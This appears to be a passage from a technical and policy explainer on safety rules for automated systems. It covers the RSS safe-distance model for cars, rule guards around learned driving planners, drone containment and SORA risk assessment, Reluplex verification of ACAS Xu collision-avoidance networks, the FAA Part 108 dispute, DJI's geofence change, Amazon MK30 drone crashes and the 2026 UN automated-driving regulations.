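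Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case within stated bounds, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time and then brakes at only b_min. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

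Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with t = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the rear car can guarantee braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the gap to about 24.

The table shows how much these assumptions affect traffic. The last column is the number of cars one lane could carry per hour if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

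| Rear car brakes at least (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most (m/s²) | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 24 m | 2,500 |
| 4 | 8 | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 4 | 10 | 48 m | 1,350 |
| 4 | No limit | 68 m | 980 |

The bottom row treats the front car as if it could stop dead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this would prevent normal traffic flow.

The top row has the opposite risk. Suppose a car follows another 24 metres behind because its makers assumed it could brake at 6 m/s², but on a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car takes the full response time allowed, the rear car hits the front car at about 45 km/h.

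### What the proof covers

The proof shows that there can be no first collision. Suppose the rear car starts at a safe distance. It can't hit the front car until the gap has become unsafe. When the gap is about to become unsafe, it is by definition still just long enough for the rear car to respond and stop in time. The rear car then makes the proper response, which prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it must wait for a safe gap before moving off, and the same argument applies from there.

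*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a computer-checked proof for movement along the lane and extends the guarantee from the mathematical model to working code.

RSS guarantees that a car following its rules never causes a collision, provided that the car perceives its surroundings correctly, its brakes and response time are as good as the formula assumes, and other road users stay within the assumed bounds. If all road users follow the rules, no collisions occur.

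A car that follows RSS can still hit someone, because RSS only guarantees that the car won't cause a collision. When a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light, RSS lets an approaching car with a green light drive at normal speed, on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car will hit them, but under RSS it isn't responsible. Many human drivers would slow down a little if the pedestrian were a small child. A developer who wants the car to do the same has to build that caution into the planner or choose stricter assumptions.

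RSS also covers only the interactions that somebody has modelled. In *Bounding the open context. Specifying safety requirements for automated driving* (University of York, 2020), Simon Burton of the engineering company Bosch sees such rules as a complement to testing on a catalogue of scenarios. He notes that neither method deals with hazards nobody has foreseen.

### When the measurements are wrong

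A checker calculates the safe gap from measured speeds and positions, so a perception error can make it miss an unsafe gap. Suppose a car is keeping the 24-metre gap from the table and estimates that the car in front is doing 20 m/s, when that car is really doing 15 m/s. The safe gap is about 35 metres, but the checker accepts 24. If the perception software misses the front car altogether, the checker has no gap to calculate.

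Road conditions can also change faster than the rules' assumptions about them. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), a report from a project to validate and improve RSS, warns that the environment can create an unsafe situation even when every vehicle follows the rules. For example, a car may reach a patch of ice that the car in front has already crossed. If the ice reduces its braking from 6 to 2 m/s², the gap it needs grows from 24 metres to about 101. According to the report, it is hard to allow for such variation without making the car too cautious to be useful.

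Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that perception is more manageable than planning. Other drivers react to what a car does, so engineers can't fully test its planning on recordings. They can test its perception that way, and use separate sensing subsystems so that one catches what another misses. If two subsystems each made a dangerous error about once in 30,000 hours, and their errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers could then test each subsystem on a realistic amount of data.

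Redundant perception systems may not fail independently, because fog can degrade cameras and lidar at the same time and two neural networks may have learned from similar data. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) come closer to independence by adding a fallback that detects objects from the geometry of lidar points, without a learned model. They acknowledge that when two perception systems disagree, the car still has to determine which one is right. Redundancy reduces the perception problem, but the proof about driving decisions still depends on statistical evidence about sensors.

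### Who chooses the numbers

A developer could make almost any car pass an RSS check by choosing convenient assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values. IEEE 2846, an industry standard published in April 2022, has since provided part of a framework by listing the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to take into account in a set of common scenarios. When one car follows another, for example, the model has to include an upper limit on how hard the front car may brake. The assumptions should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate (IEEE, 2022).

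The standard lists the variables, but developers still need to find their values, and regulators have set very few. IEEE's 2022 overview cites a German rule under which a car may assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which corresponds to the 48-metre row in the table.

Measuring real traffic doesn't settle the question either. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the IEEE method to nearly three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by a front vehicle was about 2 m/s². If a car's software used this as the limit on how hard the vehicle in front can brake, with the other values as in the first example, the formula would give a negative result, so the required gap would be zero. A car that followed so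 closely would crash the first time the vehicle in front made an emergency stop. Three hours of ordinary driving on slow roads probably contained no emergency stops, so the maximum in the data was far below the hardest foreseeable braking.

Human drivers don't offer a clear benchmark. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed more than 14 million data points from Waymo's public driving data and found that just over half of drivers strictly kept to a safe-distance rule, while the rest deviated from it to some extent. A robotaxi that always keeps the full gap will often leave room for such drivers to cut in, and then has to drop back again.

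Mobileye responds to worries about traffic flow by saying that the model can be adjusted. A computer can respond faster than a person and brake more effectively, so it may need a shorter gap. *Vision Zero* (2019) adds that engineers can substitute a different braking pattern and keep the formal guarantees. Both points are fair, but a shorter gap is safe only if the car can brake as the model assumes.

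According to the scope statement on the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, IEEE 2846 doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction, and it doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating values, with the same disclaimer.

### When rules conflict

A car in traffic has obligations to many road users at once, and under fixed rules these could conflict. RSS avoids this by design. For cars in the same lane, each obligation sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration. If the limit for the car ahead means braking at 4 m/s² or harder, and the limit for a merging car is acceleration of 3 m/s², braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. The checker can therefore handle each neighbour separately and apply the strictest limit.

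This works only because of the particular rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose. They show that adding one sensible-looking rule would stop it from working. If a car also had to speed up a little when someone approached fast from behind, it would have to accelerate and brake at the same time when another car was braking in front.

Developers who add their own rules can create the same difficulty. Waymo's cars, for example, avoid stopping on rail tracks. If the car in front stops unexpectedly just beyond a crossing, a car already on the tracks must either stop there or get too close to it. Engineers can reduce such cases by making the car wait until there is space on the far side, but they must still decide which rule gives way when that fails. A fixed ranking at least lets a regulator see the decision in advance, while a trade-off hidden in a learned planner's weights may be discovered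 only after a crash.

### Rules around a learned planner

Researchers have recently tested rule layers on end-to-end systems, whose output is especially hard to predict. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a five-rule guard to an existing driving model, TransFuser v6, without retraining it. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and how sharply the car may steer at speed. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance similar to the one in RSS. When the model issues a command that breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest permitted one.

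The researchers ran the system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a benchmark called Fail2Drive. It has 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres per route, each with a rare hazard. One route in each pair presents the hazard with familiar objects, and the other changes how the objects look or where they are. They ran every route three times.

The car completed 81.3% of the unfamiliar routes cleanly, up from 70.7%. The guard roughly halved pedestrian collisions, from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%. With the guard, the car hit fixed parts of the scene on 7.7% of routes instead of 15.0%, and other vehicles on 3.3% instead of 4.7%. In one case the model steered towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped the car because its radar rule reacts to any solid object.

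The guard caused delays. The share of routes with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more trips ran out of time. On familiar routes, the guard reduced the success rate from 93.3% to 92.3%. It also couldn't fix a bad plan. When the model's plan led into the oncoming lane, the guard could stop the car but couldn't provide a better route.

These results support the case for action limits, but the numbers are fairly small. A fall from 6.3% to 3.0% of 300 runs is roughly ten fewer pedestrian collisions. Also, the success rates without the guard came from a public leaderboard, while the researchers ran the guarded version themselves, so differences between the runs may account for some of the gain.

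Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) show the limits of a rule layer more clearly in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*. They tested a camera-only planner on 3,625 simulated five-second scenes and counted those in which it left the road or caused a collision.

| System | Scenes with an incident | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 103 | 0.936 |
| With basic hand-written safeguards | 90 | 0.924 |
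| Full system, with more rules and a retrained path generator | 45 | 0.957 |

The basic safeguards prevented only 13 of the 103 incidents, and lowered the score because the car made less progress. In most incidents, the car crossed the edge of the road by a few tens of centimetres where the planner's own map still showed road. The safeguards used the same map, so they usually missed the mistake too. Retraining the part of the model that draws the path helped much more. But on a separate set of 1,000 hidden scenes, the same basic safeguards raised the distance between incidents from 0.83 to 1.96 km, so their value evidently varies a lot with the scenes.

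Two other tests help show which rules are useful. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), an added planning and control layer cut collisions from 117 to 97 on 220 simulated routes. On a subset of 36 routes, removing the layer's geometric feasibility check raised collisions from 10 to 17, though the car drove almost the same distance. By contrast, *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a Simplex-style supervisor whose two switching conditions never triggered on the test routes. The supervisor's only effect came from permanent limits on steering and throttle, so the test doesn't show whether the switch would work in an emergency.

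Waymo uses a separate checking layer on public roads. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The onboard layer verifies the paths that Waymo's generative model produces, according to the company's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025). But Waymo (2026) describes this layer as "AI-based", whereas the checker in Sha's pattern is simple enough to prove correct. A learned checker may recognise dangers that a short list of rules would miss, and it may well make different mistakes from the planner. Waymo has to test whether it does either, however, which brings back much of the statistical testing that a small set of rules was meant to avoid.

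## How civil drones are limited

A drone in trouble can't wait on the shoulder as a car can, and it may come down on people. Niles reports in *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* that Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs about 80 pounds. If it lost all power at 200 feet, it would hit the ground at roughly 125 km/h (ignoring air resistance), with about as much energy as a 1.4-tonne car moving at 20 km/h.

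Regulators set drone safety targets for bystanders because people who live under a delivery route, unlike passengers, haven't agreed to the flights. The target in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, is that drones should pose no more risk to uninvolved people than crewed aviation does.

Pilots also already follow set procedures. Near busy airports they follow controllers' instructions, and elsewhere right-of-way rules determine who turns away from whom. These procedures work because pilots can predict each other. A drone that improvised a route around a problem could endanger other aircraft, even if the route suited its own flight. Regulators therefore usually approve one kind of flight in one kind of place, and an operator who wants to do more has to justify it.

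### The space a drone may use

Before a delivery drone can fly beyond its pilot's visual line of sight, the operator has to define the space it will use. The UK CAA's *Getting started with UK SORA* calls the planned space the flight volume. A contingency volume surrounds the flight volume, and a drone that strays into it has to start a contingency procedure, such as turning back. The ground risk buffer is a strip of land below and beyond both volumes where the drone might fall if it went out of control.

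*SORA risk assessment*, from Finland's transport agency Traficom, lists what operators should allow for when they size the volume: navigation errors, deviations from the planned path, map errors and delays. Suppose these errors come to 7 metres for the delivery drone. If the drone takes one second to react after crossing the line, it travels another 20 metres, and braking at 4 m/s² then takes 50 more. The contingency volume therefore has to be at least 77 metres wide.

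Traficom's simplest rule for the ground buffer is that its width should at least equal the drone's height above the ground, which is 60 metres here. That may be slightly too narrow. A drone that loses power at this height while flying at 20 m/s falls for 3.5 seconds and, without air resistance, travels 70 metres forward. On the same calculation, the buffer would be too narrow at this speed for any height below about 80 metres. Air resistance reduces the distance, and for drones with rotors Traficom also accepts a calculation of the actual fall.

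A geofence keeps the drone inside the approved space. Fortune (2015) described an early version from the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user near a restricted area and would not enter it. The method is simple enough to test thoroughly, but it works only if the position and the map are both correct. It also can't protect the drone from unmapped hazards inside the permitted space.

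### When the link, the battery or the position fails

One contingency plan that operators load before take-off is a lost-link procedure, which the drone follows if its radio connection to the pilot drops. Typically, the drone waits a few seconds for the signal to return, then climbs to a height that clears known obstacles and flies home along a set route. Controllers and other pilots who know the procedure can predict where the drone will go. DJI (2025) lists automatic return-to-home, triggered by a lost connection or a critically low battery, among the safety features it introduced first.

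A drone needs a procedure for low battery, but it also has to calculate whether it has enough charge to get home, allowing for the current wind as well as the distance. Suppose the delivery drone flies 6 kilometres out with an 8 m/s wind behind it, then flies back against the same wind. It covers the ground at 28 m/s on the way out and 12 m/s on the way back, so the outward trip takes about 3.6 minutes and the return takes about 8.3. On a longer trip in this wind, a drone that turned back at half charge would run out of charge before it got home.

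Losing position is harder to handle, because the geofence and the route home both depend on it. A drone that detects a loss of GPS may be able to hold its height and track its movement with a camera, or descend slowly where it is. If its position is wrong but looks normal, the drone doesn't start any procedure. Incorrect altitude readings caused two Amazon MK30 drones to crash in December 2024 during tests of a software upgrade, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

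Two safety procedures can also interfere with each other. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes Amazon's test in Oregon of Safe Contingent Land, a fallback procedure on its MK30 drone. The testers put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, which was reasonable in itself, but it hit the cart on the way down. After stopping on the ground, it made an unplanned ascent, began to oscillate and crashed. Amazon reported no mechanical fault that would have prevented normal operation.

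### Collision avoidance from a table

A drone has to detect another aircraft before it can avoid it. This is easiest when the other aircraft broadcasts its position by radio, using a system called ADS-B Out. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls aircraft "non-cooperative" if they broadcast with neither ADS-B Out nor an approved alternative (*Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, 2026). A drone can detect these aircraft only with its own sensors or with help from sensors on the ground.

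Once the drone has detected the aircraft, it has to decide what to do. Large commercial aircraft worldwide must already carry TCAS, a system that gives pilots instructions for avoiding a collision. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a newer family of systems, ACAS X, whose developers used a computer to work out the best instructions in advance.

The developers start with a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move over the next few seconds. They give a collision a very high cost and an alert a low one, so that the system doesn't order needless turns. A computer then scores each possible action in each possible situation:

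score(situation, action) = cost of the action + average of the best scores in the situations that may follow

The average gives greater weight to situations that are more likely. The computer works backwards, starting with the scores for situations in which the aircraft have either collided or passed each other. It uses those scores to calculate the scores for situations a moment earlier, and repeats this until the table is full. The best action is the one with the lowest score.

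Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and a turn carries a penalty of 10. If the chance of collision is 0.5% flying straight and 0.05% turning, the expected penalty is 50 points for flying straight and 15 for turning, so the aircraft should turn. If the other aircraft is further away and both chances are a tenth as large, the expected penalty is 5 points for flying straight and 10.5 for turning, so the aircraft should hold its course and check again a moment later.

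In flight, the aircraft only has to estimate its situation and look up the scores. Because its sensors are imperfect, the model treats the true situation as partly hidden, and the system can average the scores over the situations the aircraft may be in.

ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. The research version that Katz and colleagues studied takes seven inputs. Five describe the geometry: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the previous advisory. There are five possible advisories:

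| Advisory | Turn rate | Sideways shift after 20 seconds at 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | None | None |
| Weak left or weak right | 1.5° per second | About 260 m |
| Strong left or strong right | 3° per second | About 480 m |

The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers worried about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in less than 3 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until vertical separation is lost.

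The smaller version, a neural network, is harder to trust than the table. Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but a network also produces scores for all the values in between. Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can prove that a continuous network never gives a bad advisory between the tested points.

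### What Reluplex proved

The networks consist of units called ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive ("on"), or zero if it isn't ("off"). With each unit fixed as on or off, the network would reduce to linear equations, which standard software can solve. But each network has 300 units, so there are 2^300 possible patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

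Katz and colleagues avoided trying every combination of "on" and "off" units. Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a way of solving linear problems that is unrelated to Sha's Simplex architecture. It starts with a trial solution in which some units break the on-off rule, and repairs them one at a time. It tries a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately only after repairing that unit five times. Doing this for about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

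To check a property, the researchers asked Reluplex to find an input that violated it. If Reluplex proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried. They checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; time ran out for 4 |
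| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out |
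| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
| Three other checks for consistent behaviour | 1 each | Proved |

The 35 counterexamples came from the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory. The researchers later decided this tendency was acceptable, so the property was evidently stricter than necessary. The other counterexample exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Checking was slow, with the 41 proofs of the first property taking about 110 hours of computing.

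The properties were easy to write down because there were only five advisories. A network advises "clear of conflict" when that option's score is no higher than any of the other four, so to find a case where this advice is wrong, Reluplex searches for an input that satisfies four simple inequalities. A wrong answer is much harder to define for a car's planner, which has a huge number of possible paths.

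The small output set is only part of the reason these networks could be checked. Each network also had only five numbers as input, while a camera image has millions, and its 300 units are very few by current standards. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of cases to check can grow exponentially because of the on-off choices. Researchers are still extending the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

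The proofs also cover only which advisory the network gives. Katz and colleagues left for later the question of whether following those advisories prevents collisions. Because of the program's rounding errors, its results fall slightly short of a full mathematical guarantee. Like the RSS proof for cars, these proofs don't help if the sensors miss the other aircraft.

The team also tested whether small sensor errors could change the advisory. At three of five sample points, no change of up to 0.1 in any of the inputs, measured in the network's own units, altered the advisory. At the other two, a change somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05 was enough to alter it.

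### Approving a flight according to its risk

Several regulators, including those in Britain, Norway and Finland, use a method called SORA to decide how much an operator has to prove. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, published the current version, *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body*, in May 2024. The method has ten steps, but the outcome depends mostly on two ratings.

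The first rating, the ground risk class, reflects how much harm an uncontrolled crash could do. It depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the population density below, according to *SAIL levels explained* by the drone retailer heliguy. The second, the air risk class, runs from a to d and reflects how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft. Together they determine one of six assurance levels, called SAILs. A higher level requires stronger evidence about such things as the drone's design, its maintenance and the crew's training.

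Suppose an operator wants to deliver parcels over a suburb with a drone that is less than 3 metres across and flies at up to 30 m/s. Suppose also that the ground risk class starts at 6. The credits and the final level in this table come from an online calculator by CAA Norway, the national aviation authority.

| Step | Effect | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ground risk | | Class 6 |
| Most people are indoors, under a roof | −1 | Class 5 |
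| A parachute softens the impact | −1 | Class 4 |
| Crewed aircraft are rare at this height | Air risk class b | |
| Combine ground and air risk | | SAIL III |

These credits depend on the "robustness" of each safety measure, which in SORA combines how much protection the measure gives with how good the evidence for it is. An operator gets no credit for a parachute with weak evidence. SORA's population bands increase by a factor of ten, so a credit of one class treats the parachute as roughly equivalent to moving the flight to a place with a tenth as many people.

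Without the parachute, the ground risk would be class 5 and the operation would need SAIL IV. But if crewed aircraft were more common and the air risk rose to class c, it would need SAIL IV with or without the parachute. At class d it would need SAIL VI, the highest level, however much the operator reduced the ground risk. The method therefore encourages operators to reduce whichever risk is worse.

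The operator also has to consider what happens if the drone leaves its approved volume. According to CAA Norway's *Containment Calculation*, the adjacent area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. At 30 m/s, that is 5.4 kilometres. The population of that area and any large outdoor crowd within a kilometre of the operation affect how reliably the drone must stay inside its approved volume. A delivery route over a quiet area may therefore need a stronger geofence if it runs near a football stadium.

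### The American route

In the United States, the FAA's Part 107, finalised in 2016, covers drones of up to 55 pounds, and a 2021 amendment allows some flights over people, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. The pilot normally has to keep the drone in sight, so to fly beyond visual line of sight, operators rely on what NBAA's *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025) calls "a web of waivers and exemptions". Amazon's 80-pound MK30 is too heavy for Part 107, so the company flies it under the rules for air carriers, with an exemption.

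In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace this case-by-case system. It would allow routine BVLOS flights at low altitude for work such as deliveries, farming and inspections, but not for carrying people, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

The most disputed part of the proposal is the right of way. A drone would generally have priority over a crewed aircraft, but it would have to yield to one that was broadcasting its position or was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. It would also have to yield to any crewed aircraft in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C) or over the most densely populated areas. The requirement to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position would apply only in Class B and C airspace and over those dense areas.

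Over open country, a pilot without a transmitter might therefore have to give way to a drone that couldn't detect the aircraft. This would be hard, because a drone 2 metres wide seen from a kilometre away looks about as big as a 2-millimetre bead at arm's length. If the plane is flying at 50 m/s and the drone is flying towards it at 25 m/s, they meet about 13 seconds later.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA received discussed the right of way. Many commenters raised practical problems with making crewed aircraft yield. Others objected that detect-and-avoid equipment was too expensive and unproven, and many preferred that crewed aircraft carry transmitters. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period on these points for 14 days. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants every BVLOS drone to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they transmit.

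The dispute is partly about whether people who already use the airspace should pay for transmitters or drone operators should pay for better sensors. The pilots have the stronger safety argument, because a drone that relies on transmissions cannot detect an aircraft whose transmitter is missing or broken. But if no affordable sensor could meet the requirement, most drones could not fly.

The White House's regulatory office received the final Part 108 rule on 10 July 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed its legal deadline of 7 December, and the office was still reviewing the rule the next day (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). In the meantime, operators still need waivers and exemptions.

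### DJI gives up its enforced geofence

For years, DJI enforced limits that no regulator required. According to Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS*, a pilot had to ask DJI for special permission to fly in a Restricted Zone, while Warning Zones needed no unlocking. On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its own US map with FAA data and turned the Restricted Zones into Enhanced Warning Zones. The app now shows the pilot an alert but doesn't stop the drone. DJI had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

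DJI said it had introduced geofencing in 2013, when drone rules were sparse, and argued that the operator should bear final responsibility. It also pointed to Remote ID, a signal that works like a number plate and that most drones in the US must now broadcast. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that the FAA confirmed it doesn't require manufacturers to install geofences.

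DJI's reasoning makes sense for pilots who know the rules and for police or fire crews who have permission to fly, but less sense for careless beginners. The old geofence kept drones out of an airport's airspace, whereas Remote ID helps the authorities find the pilot after a drone has entered. In an earlier study, reported by AVweb, researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University compared drone flights with geofenced zones and found that the zones had little effect on where people flew unless they restricted the drone itself. Warnings, which DJI switched to, didn't seem to deter pilots much.

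It is harder to tell what happened after DJI's change. The FAA counted 601 drone sightings near airports between April and June 2026, up from 320 in the previous quarter (Khan, 2026, *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?*). But the increase came more than a year after the change, and people probably fly more drones in spring than in winter. Sightings can also be wrong. In June 2026, a JetBlue pilot reported a possible collision with a drone near New York, but inspectors found no sign of one.

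ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones for the FAA, analysed Remote ID signals near US airports and found flights above the 400-foot limit and close to airfields. Its researchers said the end of DJI's geofencing raised further concerns, but they didn't measure its effect separately. A useful test would compare DJI drones with other makes around the same airports, before and after the change in January 2025.

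### Two drones and a crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. The investigators' account appears on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the safety board's records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area for obstacles and finds none |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers put up a mobile crane about 1.25 miles from the drone base |
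| 09:47 | The first drone leaves on a route about 200 feet above the ground |
| 09:49 | It hits the crane |
| About 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane, which is no longer moving |

Nobody was hurt, although the first drone's battery came out and caught fire. The crane operator estimated that the crane was extended to about 197 feet and that the drones had hit it at 150 to 165 feet. Amazon normally scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The factual report on the first drone doesn't give a probable cause, but it is fairly clear from the timeline that a crane that went up just after the morning scan could stay off Amazon's map for five hours.

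The second collision is more worrying than the first. The first drone hit the crane less than two minutes after leaving the base. If the second took a similar route at a similar speed, it left about seven minutes after the first crashed. A rule that closed a route whenever a drone on it unexpectedly stopped reporting would have kept the second drone on the ground. AOPA told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes suggested a systemic problem.

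According to Niles, an Amazon spokesperson said the company was confident there had been no issue with the drones or their supporting technology. Amazon resumed flights two days after the crash and added more visual inspections for moving obstacles such as cranes. The spokesperson may be right in the narrow sense that nothing malfunctioned, since the drones flew their approved route, but the route was no longer clear. More inspections shorten the time that the map can be wrong, but only sensors on the drone can detect a crane that has gone up since the last inspection. The MK30 can detect some obstacles, as it did with the other drone in the Oregon test, but it didn't avoid the crane.

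A cargo drone accident in March 2026 had a similar cause. The drone hit a tree while descending because its operator had entered the wrong obstacle height, according to the safety board's findings (NTSB Reports, 2026). The operator had also left out a tree about 15 feet taller than the others. The drone had no lidar or comparable sensor. Investigators said such a sensor could have detected the tree and aborted the landing.

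Some obstacles are also hard for sensors to detect. Cables are thin, so most maps omit them and they are hard to pick out in a camera image. On 20 November 2026, an MK30 climbing away from a delivery in a Detroit suburb hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's roof, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*. The FAA has opened an investigation.

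## How road law rewards limited systems

Under earlier road law, the state checked the vehicle and licensed the driver, who could then choose to drive nearly anywhere. A driverless car has no licensed driver, so someone else has to decide which roads and conditions it can handle. In most places, the manufacturer proposes these by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), which a regulator accepts or rejects.

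A manufacturer that declares a limit on its system has less to prove to win approval, and it can get a permit for one area years before the system is ready for others. After a crash, the declared limit can also affect whether the manufacturer or the user pays.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules, adopted two texts with the same technical requirements. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China, and each country writes it into national law in its own way.

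Neither text binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, the regulation will be considered adopted and can take effect at the end of January 2027. The GTR has no automatic effect, and Sidley is almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations.

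The rules require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling hazards from the first design until the last car is scrapped. Auditors check this system periodically. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, monitor its cars in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. Throughout, the automated driving system (ADS) must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely on these duties more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

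In a safety case, the manufacturer chooses what to claim, and the operational design domain (ODD) determines how broad that claim is, whereas a fixed test would set the same requirements for every car. Sidley says the ODD description must contain geographic limits, types and conditions of road, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the car will meet.

The manufacturer then has to test that whole domain. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation No. 185, which require the test plan to explain how the manufacturer selected scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and to state the metrics and targets it used. Assessors can reject a safety case whose tests fall short. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it benefits from a strict reading, but the quoted wording supports that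 reading.

Limiting a system's domain reduces the testing a manufacturer has to do, but each limit adds a boundary that it also has to test. Suppose a manufacturer divides its domain into eight types of road, five kinds of weather and three levels of light, and runs 200 scenarios for each of the 120 combinations, or 24,000 in total. If it excludes snow and two types of road, 72 combinations and 14,400 scenarios remain. The regulation also requires scenarios at and beyond the boundary, including ones in which the system has to start a fallback, so the manufacturer must still show what the car does when snow begins to fall. If that takes 50 scenarios for each of the 18 remaining combinations of road and light, the total rises to 15,300, not counting tests of the places where an excluded road begins.

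### What the rules require at the edge

Under the UN texts, a feature that relies on a "fallback user", as at Level 3, must check that this person is ready before it hands over control at the edge of its domain. If nobody responds, it must bring the car to a mitigated risk condition. A feature without a fallback user, as at Level 4, must reach that condition by itself.

Either way, the car has to recognise the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on EU, Swiss and German rules, includes this among the tasks an automated driving system (ADS) must perform independently. A legal duty to do this doesn't show that it is technically possible in every case.

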